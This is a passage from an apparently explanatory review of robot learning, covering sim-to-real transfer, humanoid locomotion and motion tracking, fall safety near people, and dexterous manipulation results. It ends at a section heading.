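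Training across a wide range of simulated conditions can make a policy too conservative. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each metre per second of walking speed and loses 5 points if it slips. On the real floor, it can walk at up to 2 m/s without slipping. If the limit on the simulated floors varies between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s, with every value equally likely, the best single speed is 1.8 m/s. If the range widens to between 0.5 and 3.5 m/s, the best speed falls to 0.5 m/s, where the robot never slips and scores 0.5. Walking at 1 m/s would cause a slip on one floor in six and lower the average score to about 0.17. A robot trained on the wider range would therefore cross the real floor at a quarter of the speed that floor allows.

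The policy moves slowly because it has to use one speed without information about which floor it is on. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns of the same effect in tasks that need precision, and recommends measuring the important quantities first and randomising only what remains uncertain. Work on a real quadruped in 2018 supports this advice. According to He and Xu, randomising the physics was not enough by itself, and the policy transferred only after the researchers improved the motor model. Adding variation does not always help. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), randomising the motor gains brought no clear benefit on the real robot.

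Some methods train for the worst cases in the range of simulated conditions, which makes sense when a fall would be expensive and the terrain is unknown. Others adjust the range during training. Automatic domain randomisation starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy improves. OpenAI used it in 2019 for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. SimOpt, also from 2019, shifts the range until simulated motions resemble real ones.

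### Working out the conditions while moving

In the example, a robot able to tell which floor it was on could walk at each floor's limit and average 2 m/s. Two related methods train policies to get closer to this.

In teacher–student training, a student policy learns to copy a teacher that has simulator information the student doesn't receive. In 2020, Lee and colleagues trained a student to control the ANYmal robot using a history of the robot's joint and body measurements. The robot crossed varied terrain without any real-world training.

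The student's task is harder when it relies on cameras. Xue, Ben and colleagues gave the teacher the positions of objects and tables and the forces on the fingertips, while the student received camera images and joint measurements. During the student's training, half the simulated robots followed the teacher's actions and half followed the student's. In both halves, the student learned to match the actions the teacher would have taken. A student trained only on robots that followed the teacher had no practice recovering from its own mistakes and performed poorly on the real robot.

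A student can still fail because it lacks information the teacher has. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid policy called DoorMan. Its teachers opened simulated doors 80–90% of the time, but the students levelled off at 50–70%. Further RL, which rewarded the students mainly for success, raised their rate to 81–86%. They learned to keep the door handle in view, which the teachers had never needed to do.

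*Rapid motor adaptation* (RMA), introduced by Kumar and colleagues in 2021, estimates the hidden conditions more directly. Training has two phases. The policy first learns to walk with the help of a short code $z$, computed from the simulator's true values for things like friction and payload. A second network, $\phi$, then learns to estimate that code from the robot's recent motion. On the real robot, only the estimate is available:

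$$\hat z_t = \phi(\text{recent states and actions}), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, \hat z_t)$$

If a foot slides further than expected from the last commands, the estimate changes and the policy adjusts the robot's gait. On a small quadruped this took a fraction of a second. The robot is recognising conditions similar to those it met in training, rather than learning in the usual sense, because no network changes its parameters during the walk. It may therefore misjudge conditions that the simulator never contained. This approach suits walking because every step tests the ground again, whereas a robot hand may have only one chance to find out how fragile an egg is.

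### Thousands of robots on one graphics card

All these methods need a lot of simulated experience. Around 2021, the simulator Isaac Gym moved both the physics and the learning onto a single graphics processor (GPU), which made training 100 to 1,000 times faster than when ordinary processors ran the physics. Rudin and colleagues relied on this change to simulate their 4,096 ANYmals.

Faster training lets engineers correct mistakes sooner, though it doesn't make the simulated physics more accurate. They train a policy, watch it fail on the robot, fix the simulator and train again. Seo and colleagues cite this cycle as their reason for wanting to train a walking humanoid in 15 minutes. Their training included rough ground, delayed actions, and random changes to mass, friction and motor gains. In the ordinary setting, the robot received a push every 5 to 10 seconds.

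Training with images is slower because the computer must render a view for every simulated robot. Xue, Ben and colleagues used 16 GPUs to train the teacher and 64 for the student. With one or two GPUs, the teacher never reached a high success rate, while with 8 to 16 it passed 90%. They also started many training attempts partway through the task, at states taken from 200 demonstrations people had recorded in the simulator. Without these starting points, the teacher's success rate stayed below 10%.

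### Results on real robots

The evidence of successful transfer is strong for walking. *Physical AI* describes zero-shot transfer as routine for legged robots when training includes randomised physics and learned motor models. Seo and colleagues trained a walking policy in 15 minutes and used four GPUs to train motion-copying policies, including one for a dance. They ran their policies on two real humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1, and a G1 completed a dance lasting more than two minutes. These demonstrations show that the policies transfer, but they don't measure how much performance was lost.

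Researchers have counted successes more often for tasks that combine walking and handling. Xue, Ben and colleagues' G1 walked between two tables, put down one object, picked up another and turned round. It completed 54 of 59 consecutive attempts, or 92%, at 20.2 seconds each. An expert teleoperating the same robot succeeded every time and took 21.4 seconds, while a person with about an hour's practice succeeded 73% of the time. The result is impressive for a policy that had never trained on a real robot, but at the policy's success rate, the robot has only about a 41% chance of completing ten cycles in a row.

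DoorMan opened real doors with an 83% success rate, compared with 80% for expert teleoperators and 60% for beginners, and it was about 23% faster than the experts. It used an ordinary colour camera and had not trained on any of the test doors. Its success rate is best treated as a tie with the experts', because reliably detecting a true difference of three points would take roughly 2,600 attempts by each side. Teleoperators also can't feel the spring in the handle or the weight of the door through a virtual-reality headset, so matching them is much easier than matching a person who opens the door by hand.

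Rayyan and colleagues trained their bowl-fetching policy on 150,000 demonstrations, nearly all in different virtual scenes. A scripted controller with access to the simulator's exact state generated the demonstrations in about 40 GPU-hours. Imitating more than 50,000 of them did not raise the policy's success rate above 67%, partly because the script switched from walking to grasping based on a signal the policy could not observe. RL that rewarded only success raised the rate to 83%.

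Their comparison of different designs shows how badly a simulated score can predict a real one:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the script | 67% | 56.7% | 30 |
| Copying, then RL | 83% | 73.3% | 30 |
| Copying, with a different image network | 42% | 0% | 10 |
| Copying, with absolute joint targets | 45% | 0% | 10 |

The fourth policy specified where each joint should be, while the first two specified changes from the current position. If its true success rate on the robot had been 45%, the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about 1 in 400, so the collapse was almost certainly real. The best policy's gap of 9.7 points is much less certain. With 30 real attempts, its standard error is about 9 points, so the true gap could be close to zero or twice as large.

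Robot arms have been tested on a larger scale. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a VLA model trained on simulated demonstrations of moving rigid objects and opening doors and drawers. The model succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real attempts to pick up and place objects on a table. π0.5, which was trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, had a success rate of 39.2% on the same tests. In a separate test with a mobile robot, a version trained specifically for doors grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, though hardware faults contributed to the failures.

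*MolmoB0T* concludes that the main barrier to using simulation for general manipulation is a shortage of large and varied virtual worlds, and that the gap between simulation and reality matters less. Xue, Ben and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect simulation alone to fall short of general-purpose walking and handling in the near future, because somebody would have to model every oil stain and cardboard box. The evidence in *MolmoB0T* is persuasive for picking up rigid objects, where success depends mostly on shape and position. It is weak evidence about tasks in which friction, stiffness or flow decides the outcome, and those tasks are the reason for their pessimism.

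### Where the gap remains wide

The gap is clearest with cloth. In 2018, Matas and colleagues trained an arm in simulation with randomised images and physics. The real arm succeeded about 90% of the time at the easiest cloth task, but only about 40% at diagonal folding and 47% at hanging. Later researchers did better by transferring something other than a complete policy. One system from 2021 learned in simulation to match points between two images of a fabric, which let it recognise how far the cloth was from its goal. It averaged 80.3% success over ten real tasks. According to He and Xu, changing what is transferred has helped more than randomising the simulation more heavily. They still rate soft objects as having the widest gap, and the studies' tests differ too much to rank the methods.

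Simulators can already model many liquids, grains and foods, and Xue, Ben and colleagues believe that with enough effort engineers could simulate scooping rice or cutting garlic. But each task would need its own careful tuning of material properties. For a household robot that handles hundreds of substances, this tuning could take more work than collecting real data.

Fine touch also transfers poorly, because the signal depends on tiny forces and surface details. He and Xu place touch transfer roughly where visual transfer stood in 2018. Some touch sensors produce images, so researchers can borrow methods developed for cameras, but a simulator that renders the sensor's skin realistically can still get the force wrong.

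A cluttered home is hard to simulate because it contains many things that can interact in many ways. AI systems have begun to do some of this modelling. *Physical AI* describes a test where a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned videos of a robot's workspace into simulated scenes and wrote programs to do the tasks in them. Of 18 tasks, 10 worked in simulation, and 8 of those also worked on the real robots. This weakens the argument that modelling the world by hand will always take too much work. But on a harder benchmark of 222 videos, the best of nine agent systems rebuilt the scene and its behaviour well enough to complete the task only 25.5% of the time, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help. A reconstruction can look right but still have faults, such as a drawer that won't open. GPT-6 Astra recovered the shapes of objects more accurately than any other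 agent, but its success rate was only 10.7%.

Engineers can also simulate the specific place where a robot will work. A 2024 system called RialTo used scans of real scenes to build simulations, trained policies in them with RL, and transferred the policies back to the robot. Across eight tasks, this raised success under varied conditions by more than 67 percentage points compared with imitation learning alone. But a home changes every day, so the simulation would need regular updates or the policy would have to tolerate the changes.

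### Learned models as simulators

A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. Many generate video, so engineers can train a policy in the predicted images. Because the network learns from recordings, nobody has to write equations for how a towel or a puddle moves. Aljalbout and colleagues expect this could narrow the gap.

Generated video is already useful for producing training data. In *DreamGen* (2025), which *Physical AI* describes, researchers adapted a video generator to a humanoid and used it to generate videos of new tasks. Another network inferred the actions that would cause the motion in each video. The researchers had real demonstrations of only one pick-and-place task in one environment, but after training on the generated examples, the robot performed 22 new behaviours, some in unfamiliar places.

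Such a model's errors come from gaps in its data. Demonstrations mostly end well, so a model trained on them tends to predict that actions will succeed. A policy could learn a careless grasp that lifts a cup in the generated video but drops it in reality. Adding recordings of unsupervised robot play, which include slips and collisions, helps correct this. Small errors can also build up from frame to frame until the predicted scene no longer resembles anything the action could have caused. Ordinary video also contains no direct measurement of force, which is often the information a policy needs most.

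These errors are harder to fix than those of a conventional simulator. If a simulated box slides too far, an engineer can raise its friction coefficient. A video model has no such setting, so engineers also can't randomise friction in the usual way. World models therefore mostly replace errors in the physics that engineers specified with errors on events that the recordings don't contain. That may be an improvement for cloth, where the equations are hard to calibrate and video is plentiful, but it isn't for a tight-fitting plug, where the force matters and the camera shows almost nothing.

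Both kinds of simulator still have to be checked against real robots. *Physical AI* adds that the recordings used to fit a simulator can't also prove that it is accurate, so some real trials have to be reserved for testing.

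## Legged locomotion: what has been learned and what is missing

The walking policies that Hwangbo and colleagues trained for ANYmal in 2019 worked only on flat ground in a laboratory. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues described the robot trotting through mud, sand, rubble, thick vegetation, snow and running water, using body sensors but no camera. Before then, engineers had tried to handle rough ground with increasingly complex hand-designed controllers, and nobody had reported dynamic walking in such varied natural terrain.

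A blind robot detects a step only by hitting it, which limits its speed. Miki, Lee and colleagues therefore added measurements of the terrain ahead in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022). Dust, fog, water and smoke can spoil these measurements, so the policy also learned when to rely on its body sensors instead, without a hand-written rule for switching. This controller ran on the four ANYmals of the team that won the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence agency's underground robotics competition. The robots explored more than 1,700 metres of tunnels, urban spaces and caves without a fall.

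In Google DeepMind's *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023; journal version 2024), miniature humanoids trained with RL played one-on-one soccer, got up after falls and responded to their opponent. By then RL was clearly better than hand design for agile walking, but only on quadrupeds and very small humanoids.

### Following a recorded movement

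ANYmal learned from task rewards, such as a reward for matching a commanded speed. Task rewards specify too little for a larger humanoid. Rewarding the robot for moving forward at 1 m/s doesn't specify what its arms should do, and random noise in 29 joints rarely produces a useful motion.

*Motion tracking* fills that gap with recordings of people. Engineers record a movement with motion capture, adjust it to the robot's limb lengths and joint limits (a step called retargeting), and then reward a simulated robot for following it frame by frame. In the version that Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use, the main reward is

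$$r = \sum_{\chi} \exp\left(-\bar e_\chi / \sigma_\chi^2\right)$$

The sum runs over four quantities: the position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate of selected body parts. For each quantity, $\bar e_\chi$ is the mean squared difference between robot and recording, and $\sigma_\chi$ sets the tolerance. If the tolerance for position is 30 cm, a robot whose parts are all 10 cm off earns 0.89 out of 1, and one whose parts are all 30 cm off earns 0.37. Before each comparison, the program moves the recording to the robot's current location and heading, so a robot that has drifted half a metre across the floor doesn't lose reward for every limb. The only remaining penalties are for reaching joint limits, changing the action abruptly and knocking body parts together.

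Recordings also ease the exploration problem. An attempt can begin at any moment of the recording, with the robot already in the right pose and moving at the right speed, so the policy can practise landing a cartwheel before it has learned the take-off. Liao and colleagues start more attempts in the one-second stretches where the robot fails most. With this adjustment, the policy learned long recordings that included cartwheels and jumping spins in 8,000 to 10,000 rounds of training, whereas without it the policy had still not learned them after 30,000.

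Liao and colleagues ran 29 difficult motion clips on a real G1 robot, 1.3 m tall. The clips included two cartwheels in a row, jumps with a full turn, and falling and getting up. The policies had rehearsed every one of these movements, and only the real machine and floor were new. They used no camera images, so they would not have adjusted to a chair in the way. The same limit applies to many robot videos. Boston Dynamics' Atlas learned an elaborate soccer kick for a Hyundai advertising campaign from motion capture, retargeting and RL, according to Tech Times' *Boston Dynamics Atlas Nails Ghost Rabona for World Cup* (2026). The kick shows excellent control of the body, but only in one rehearsed movement.

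Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, tested whether a policy can track movements it has never practised. They trained one policy on about 700 hours of motion capture, using 128 GPUs for a week. In simulation it followed 99.6% of clips from movement categories absent from training, and a real G1 completed 123 of 124 clips. To count as a success, the robot had to keep the heights of its pelvis, hands and feet within 25 cm of the recording, which rules out falls but doesn't require precision. The average error in the feet was 53.7 mm on the real robot and 29.0 mm in simulation, while the upper body was almost equally accurate in both. Errors in the simulator's contact model affect the feet most because they touch the floor.

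Luo and colleagues think tracking improves with more data because every frame supplies a target pose, whereas a task reward must be redesigned for each new skill. They also compared their policy with OpenHomie, a controller trained specifically to walk at a commanded speed. For the tracking policy, a second network turned each speed command into a movement to follow. In simulation, with commands from 0 to 5 m/s, the tracking policy stayed up in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. These totals exaggerate the difference at ordinary walking speeds, because OpenHomie's results dropped sharply only above about 2 m/s. If the commands were evenly spread, a controller that always stayed up below 2 m/s and always fell above it would survive 40% of runs, close to OpenHomie's 43%.

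Tracking and task rewards also combine well. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy for the full-size Figure 02 robot. The reward combined resemblance to recorded human walking, including heel strikes and arm swings, with terms for speed, power use and resistance to pushes. The policy used only body sensors and was trained in simulation on trips, slips, shoves and varied terrain. Ten real robots then walked with the same network and no individual tuning, which shows that one policy can cope with small differences between machines. Figure gave no fall rate, so the result is little evidence of reliability.

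### Choosing a move by sight

A robot that only follows recordings needs someone to choose the recording. In *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the policy made that choice, using images from an onboard depth camera and a simple command for speed and direction. Depending on the obstacle, the G1 robot stepped over it, vaulted it, climbed up it or rolled off it.

Recordings of parkour are scarce, often one or two clips of a few seconds per skill. Wu and colleagues generated more examples from them with *motion matching*, a technique from video games. A program searches the last few strides before a recorded vault for the frame that best fits the character's current pose and path, and continues from there. This joins running to vaulting, with approaches from many distances and on either leg. They then used RL to train a separate teacher policy for each skill, and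 trained a single camera-based student policy from all the teachers.

When Wu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that was rewarded only for matching a commanded speed, it cleared every 36 cm obstacle but none at 58 or 76 cm. It tried to step over the taller obstacles and never learned to climb them with its arms. With the full method, it cleared 99% of the 58 cm obstacles and 95% of the 76 cm ones.

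Copying the teachers was not enough by itself either. A student trained only to copy succeeded 3% of the time on the 76 cm obstacle at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. It put its hands in the right place and then stalled, because pulling the body up takes a short burst of torque, and missing that burst hardly affects the average copying error. RL raised the success rate to 95% because it accounts for whether the whole attempt succeeds.

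On the real robot, the policy climbed a 1.25 m wall, 96% of the G1's height, in 3.63 seconds. It had trained on only one obstacle at a time, so full courses, including a continuous 60-second run, were new to it. When people moved obstacles by about half a metre during a run, the robot adjusted its approach. These real-robot results are demonstrations, and the success rates come from simulation.

Ladders leave much less room for error, since a foot placed five centimetres off can miss the rung. In *LadderMan*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from a single recorded climb. They trained expert policies in simulation on ladders with different slopes and rung spacings, with extra reward for putting each hand and foot on the correct rung. They then trained one policy that used a depth camera, and an operator told it only whether to go up or down. The real G1 succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts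 on the ladder used for the recording, and in 6 and 7 of 10 on two commercial ladders. It took about 3.4 seconds per rung, compared with 3.2 for people.

Vision made most of the difference. In simulation, a policy without a camera never exceeded a 49% success rate, even on ladders with a slope and rung spacing close to those in the recording, while the camera-based policy passed 95% on a wide range of ladders. On the real robot, Zhao and colleagues cleaned up the depth images with a large pretrained vision network. Without this step, the robot completed 3, 0 and 2 climbs out of 10 on the three ladders. RL also mattered, since a student policy that only copied the experts completed 2, 0 and 0.

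The two commercial ladders were new to the robot, but their slopes and spacings were within the range tested in simulation. The system still cannot climb vertical ladders. Once the robot reached the top, a person teleoperated its arms to change a light bulb or straighten a picture.

### Reacting to things that move

In *Reflex*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to catch thrown cartons against its chest, using only a colour-and-depth camera on its torso to track the box. The box arrives about a second after release, and in that time the robot has to predict its path, step into place and raise its forearms, then absorb the impact.

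The policy first learned to catch in simulation with the box's position and speed supplied directly, helped by recordings of human movement. A vision network then learned to estimate what the policy needed from the last 25 images and the camera's motion. A single image shows where the box is but not how fast it is moving, and without the image history the catch rate in simulation fell by 36 percentage points on centred throws.

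In the real tests, people threw the boxes. Each figure for the real robot comes from 20 throws, and each human figure from 60 throws to three people:

| Throwing distance | Robot in simulation | Real robot | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 90.2% | 65% | 85.0% |
| 5 m | 43.0% | 40% | 68.3% |
| 7 m | 13.3% | 15% | 28.3% |

Almost all the simulated throws from 5 m, and all those from 7 m, were faster than any in training, which probably explains much of the drop in simulation. At 2.5 m the robot had practised similar throws, but it still scored 25 points lower on the real machine than in simulation. With only 20 throws, the 95% interval on a real result extends up to about 20 points either way, so at short range the robot may be fairly close to human performance or well below it.

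Soccer adds an opponent who adapts. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes how the company's robot model, S1, learned in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. Scoring was the only objective. The simulated play totaled more than 140 years, about 1,500 times the experience in Rudin and colleagues' stair-climbing run. Skild reports that the policy learned to shield the ball, tackle and recover from falls, and a real G1 has played against a person.

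Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years* (2026) explains that before training on the single objective, S1 practised dribbling and kicking drills, each with its own reward and a human movement to follow. S1 had therefore rehearsed the basic movements, though the tactics were new. The parkour and ladder results follow the same pattern, in which human recordings bring the policy near useful movements and a task reward then improves on them. Skild has not yet published details of the training and transfer, so it is hard to judge how well the robot tracks the ball and its opponent with its own sensors, and a filmed game does not establish how often it succeeds.

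### Footholds, loads and energy

Parkour walls and ladder rungs have simple shapes, but a child's bedroom floor has cables, clothes and toys, only some of which will bear a robot's weight. A depth image shows an object's shape but not its strength or value, so a footstool and a sleeping dog may look much alike. Wu and colleagues list this lack of scene understanding as a limit of their system. Their camera also has a short range and a narrow view, so a fast-moving robot sometimes has to commit to a move before the whole obstacle is visible.

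Four-legged robots are further along than humanoids at using precise footholds. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), a robot running one policy crossed stairs, hurdles, stepping stones, gaps and fallen branches with onboard sensing and computing, and briefly reached 6 m/s while dropping off obstacles. For humanoids, Luo and colleagues connected their tracking policy to a VLA model trained on 200 demonstrations of opening a pedal bin. The robot found the pedal and stepped on it in 7 of 10 trials. It placed its foot by sight, but with only one kind of target on an otherwise ordinary floor.

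Carrying a load changes how a robot must balance. If a 35 kg robot holds a 10 kg box 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by about 9 cm, much of the way to its toes. The robot must lean back or bend its knees, and the box may block its camera's view of the floor.

Jia and colleagues tested a full sequence in which the G1 caught a box, carried it 7.8 m, handed it to a person and walked back. It caught the box in 13 of 20 trials, but almost half of those failed before the end of the carry, leaving 7, and only 5 completed the whole sequence. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a G1 put a drill in a box and carried the box to a shelf in 7 of 10 trials. Vendors make much larger claims. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* credits Skild's software with adapting to payloads of up to 1.5 times a robot's body weight, but a customer story on a supplier's website is weak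 evidence of how well a humanoid can carry furniture.

Energy use determines how long a robot can work, but it gets less attention than agility. Luo and colleagues say they did not treat it formally, and Liao and colleagues' three penalties don't include it. Suppose a 60 kg humanoid has a cost of transport of 1 and a one-kilowatt-hour battery. Walking at 1 m/s takes about 590 watts, so the battery lasts 1.7 hours. At a cost of transport of 0.3, it would last 5.7 hours.

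People save energy by storing it in their tendons and reusing it at the next step. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that decades of research have not made robots that walk this way as practical as current motor-driven designs. A commenter on the essay who appears to speak for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, said that older versions of Digit had fibreglass springs and that motors can now imitate the springiness. Motors that imitate springs can soften a step, but they recover less energy than good springs do.

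### Falling near people

Brooks's essay is mostly about touch, but it also contains the best-known argument that walking humanoids are unsafe to stand beside. Brooks has long experience in robotics, including founding a company that sold thousands of factory robots. He also has a commercial interest in wheels, because he now works at a company that builds wheeled warehouse robots.

Humanoids will be centimetres away from someone if they work in spaces built for people, and especially if they help frail people out of bed. According to Brooks, current humanoids stay upright by using powerful motors to pump energy into the body whenever it starts to tip. If the robot recovers, its legs push that energy back into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds, but if it doesn't, they swing through the air with a lot of kinetic energy and strike whatever is in the way. A robot twice the size needs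 eight times the energy, so we can't infer much about large humanoids from small ones that seem safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot and doesn't expect regulators to certify such robots for shared spaces until someone invents a safer way to walk.

The factor of eight comes from mass. If every length grows by a factor $s$, volume and mass grow by $s^3$, which is 8 for a doubling. That is the right factor for a limb swinging at the same speed as before. In a fall, the centre of mass also drops further:

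$$E = mgh \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{E_{\text{large}}}{E_{\text{small}}} = s^3 \times s = s^4$$

Doubling the size therefore multiplies the energy of a fall by 16, so Brooks understated this part of the case.

Enlarging the G1 to 1.75 m, a scale factor of about 1.35, would multiply its mass by 2.4 and its fall energy by 3.3. That is still a serious increase, but far less than the 16-fold increase in fall energy from doubling its height. Doubling is the wrong comparison here because it would make the robot 2.6 m tall.

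The small robot isn't harmless either. A G1 weighs about 35 kg. If its centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from 1.75 m. How badly that would hurt someone depends on which part of the robot hits them, how hard the surface is and how much of the energy goes into the floor. The 3-metre rule looks reasonable for an adult-sized machine, which can reach nearly 2 metres if it topples without bending, and further if it stumbles first.

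Brooks's account of how humanoids balance is out of date for at least some of them. He writes that they mostly use a version of the *zero-moment point* method, perhaps with RL added on top. The zero-moment point is the point on the ground about which the contact forces have no tendency to tip the robot, and a controller keeps the robot upright by holding that point inside the area under its feet. Brooks adds that the method needs force sensors in the soles and that the RL versions need a very stiff body. But the tracking policies from Liao and colleagues and from Luo and colleagues don't take foot forces as an input, and their rewards depend on how closely the robot matches a recording rather than on the position of any balance point. Liao and colleagues also chose low joint stiffness so that the legs would yield on impact.

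This correction weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because soft joint settings don't make metal limbs lighter and gravity supplies the energy of a fall whatever the controller does. Liao and colleagues also report, consistent with part of Brooks's account, that typical RL policies often behave erratically after a robot falls or gets obstructed. Another of their policies, a diffusion model that generates movements by repeatedly removing noise from a random sequence, mostly stayed still in such situations, so people could safely lift the robot back into position. The thrashing therefore depends partly on the training method, and engineers can reduce it.

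They can also reduce the energy. A G1 enlarged to 1.75 m would weigh 85 kg and release 3.3 times as much energy in a fall as the original, while a 60 kg robot of the same height would release 2.3 times as much. Halving a swinging leg's mass halves its kinetic energy, and halving its speed cuts that energy to a quarter. These reductions are limited because a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows more slowly than its weight as a robot gets bigger, and because a robot with slower legs can't catch itself as quickly.

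A robot could also learn to fall well by crouching early, bending its limbs on impact and turning away from people. Wu and colleagues' G1 dropped from a 1.25 m platform, landed on its feet and absorbed the impact with its legs. Its centre of mass fell further than it would in a topple from standing, so the joints can evidently absorb much of the energy of an ordinary fall. But the landing was rehearsed and the motors were working. A robot that loses power can't crouch, and one in a narrow corridor may have no safe direction to fall.

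Wheels address the danger of falling more directly, because a wide base with three or more wheels stays upright when the power fails, as long as the robot keeps its weight low and doesn't reach too far. Brooks predicts that many machines sold as humanoids will soon have wheels for feet, at first two and later perhaps more. A robot on two side-by-side wheels still needs active balance, so much of the danger would remain. A stable wheeled base can't climb stairs or ladders, which matters little in a warehouse or a single-storey flat but rules out some of the work that justifies legs.

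Factories can keep walking robots and people apart for now, but a robot that steadies an elderly person on the way to the bathroom has to work within reach of that person. The reader who wrote about Digit pointed out that industry already accepts fenced work areas for other robots, and said that work is under way to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids. The reader also called 24 months a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its fenced area, and then only in industry. Brooks replied that such timelines are always conservative until they aren't, and that safety approval is hard to get even for wheeled robots.

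## Dexterity: hands, touch and fine control

A robot that can walk or roll to the kitchen sink still needs hands to wash the dishes. Picking up a plate is *grasping*, in which the fingers close, friction holds the plate, and the hand and plate then move together. *Dexterous manipulation* means moving and reorienting an object through controlled contact, often with several fingers. For example, people who take a key out of a pocket often turn it between thumb and fingers until the blade points at the lock. As they do, they release and regrip the key one finger at a time and deliberately let it roll or slip.

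A robot can repeat a rehearsed motion quickly without being dexterous. A factory arm can put the same part in the same hole every few seconds for years because a fixture presents each part in the same position. If the part shifts by a centimetre, the arm may miss. A dexterous robot corrects its movement when the object is out of position, so a video of a robot working quickly and cleanly is weak evidence of dexterity unless the object's starting position varies between attempts.

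### OpenAI's robot hand

The Shadow Dexterous Hand has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, and tendons move its joints. It went on sale in 2005, but few people used it because it was so hard to control. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used RL to train it to turn a block to a target orientation. When the block came within about 23 degrees of the target, the policy received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target, plus 5 for reaching a target and minus 20 for a drop.

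The policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience in a plain simulator. With randomised physics it needed about 100 years, which took 50 hours to compute. The extra practice was essential on the real hand, where the policy trained with randomisation reached a median of 13 targets in a row and the one trained without it reached none. Its ten real trials with randomisation ranged from 1 to 50 targets, and its median in simulation was 50, the maximum. A policy without memory reached a median of only 3.5.

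The policy learned several human grasps without human demonstrations, and it learned to pass the block from finger to finger. It often pinched with the little finger, which has an extra joint on this hand. But the median fell to 5 with an eight-sided prism, even after further training, and the hand managed only a few turns with a ball. The hand also worked inside a cage where 16 tracking cameras located its fingertips. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not use the hand's touch sensors, which would have been difficult to simulate. The sensors measured the pressure in a small fluid-filled balloon, and that pressure also varies with temperature and the weather.

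A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same type of hand to manipulate a harder object in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A standard program chose the moves to solve the puzzle, and the policy learned only to carry them out, by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. Cameras tracked the cube's position, but the angle of each face was difficult to read from images, so some experiments used a cube with built-in sensors.

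Training took roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the solution needed 15 face turns, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. A hand that completed each turn 94% of the time would also finish 26 turns about 20% of the time. These results showed that a policy trained in simulation could control a complicated object with real fingers, but not that it could do so dependably.

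### Twenty assembly tasks and one reward

In both OpenAI projects, the hand started with the object in its palm. Assembly is harder to explore because the robot has to find, grasp, turn and fit a part before it achieves anything. In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on a standard test board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The board has twenty tasks involving pegs, gears, electrical connectors and nuts, with parts as small as 4 mm across. They worked entirely in simulation, using an arm with an ordinary two-finger gripper.

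The policy received a reward of 1 when the part was within 1 mm of its final position and nothing for getting closer. The only other term was a small charge for effort and fast movement. To ease the exploration problem, many training attempts began partway through the task, with the part already in the gripper, near its hole or partly inserted. As the *AlphaNIST* project page notes, these were only starting states, not demonstrations. The program chose starting state $i$ with a probability

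$$q_i \propto \varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat p_i\,(1-\hat p_i)}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the policy's recent success rate from that state and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps every state in use. The square root is 0.5 for a state the policy solves half the time, about 0.1 for one it solves 99% of the time, and 0 for one it never solves. Practice therefore shifts to harder starts as the policy masters the easier ones.

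The shared policy succeeded 98.2% of the time across all its starting states. Twenty separate policies, each trained on one task, averaged 81.4% and used 39 times as much computing in total. The separate policies succeeded at most 0.3% of the time with the smallest nut, peg and rod, because they never learned to pick up such small parts reliably. The shared policy apparently learned to do this by practicing on larger parts.

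More surprisingly, the shared policy's success fell to 17.8% when Zhang and colleagues added the usual hints, which are small rewards for moving towards the part and lining it up. They suggest that the hints favoured different partial solutions for differently shaped parts. They tried only one weighting of the hints, so a better one might do less harm. The simple reward, without hints, also needed a great deal of practice to work. In a separate evaluation, success rose from 38.6% with about 1,000 simulated robots to 97.4% with about 256,000.

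The policy's tactics fit the definition of dexterity although it controlled only two fingers. It dropped a peg it was holding by the middle and picked it up near one end, leaving enough of the peg free to go into the hole. It pressed a connector against the board to turn it, and tapped one side of a small nut to drive it along its thread. Other policies, trained to fit several parts and rewarded only when all were in place, completed ten parts 84% of the time. That equals about 98.3% per part, so handling ten at once added few failures beyond the ordinary rate.

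This is strong evidence that trial and error can find long, delicate sequences of contact without demonstrations, but it doesn't yet show that the sequences work on real parts. The simulator gave the policy the shape and position of the part, the hole and the robot, whereas real cameras give noisy measurements and the gripper often hides the part. Tight fits may also be easier in simulation than in reality. Zhang and colleagues plan to test the method on a physical board.

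### Real hands, with and without touch

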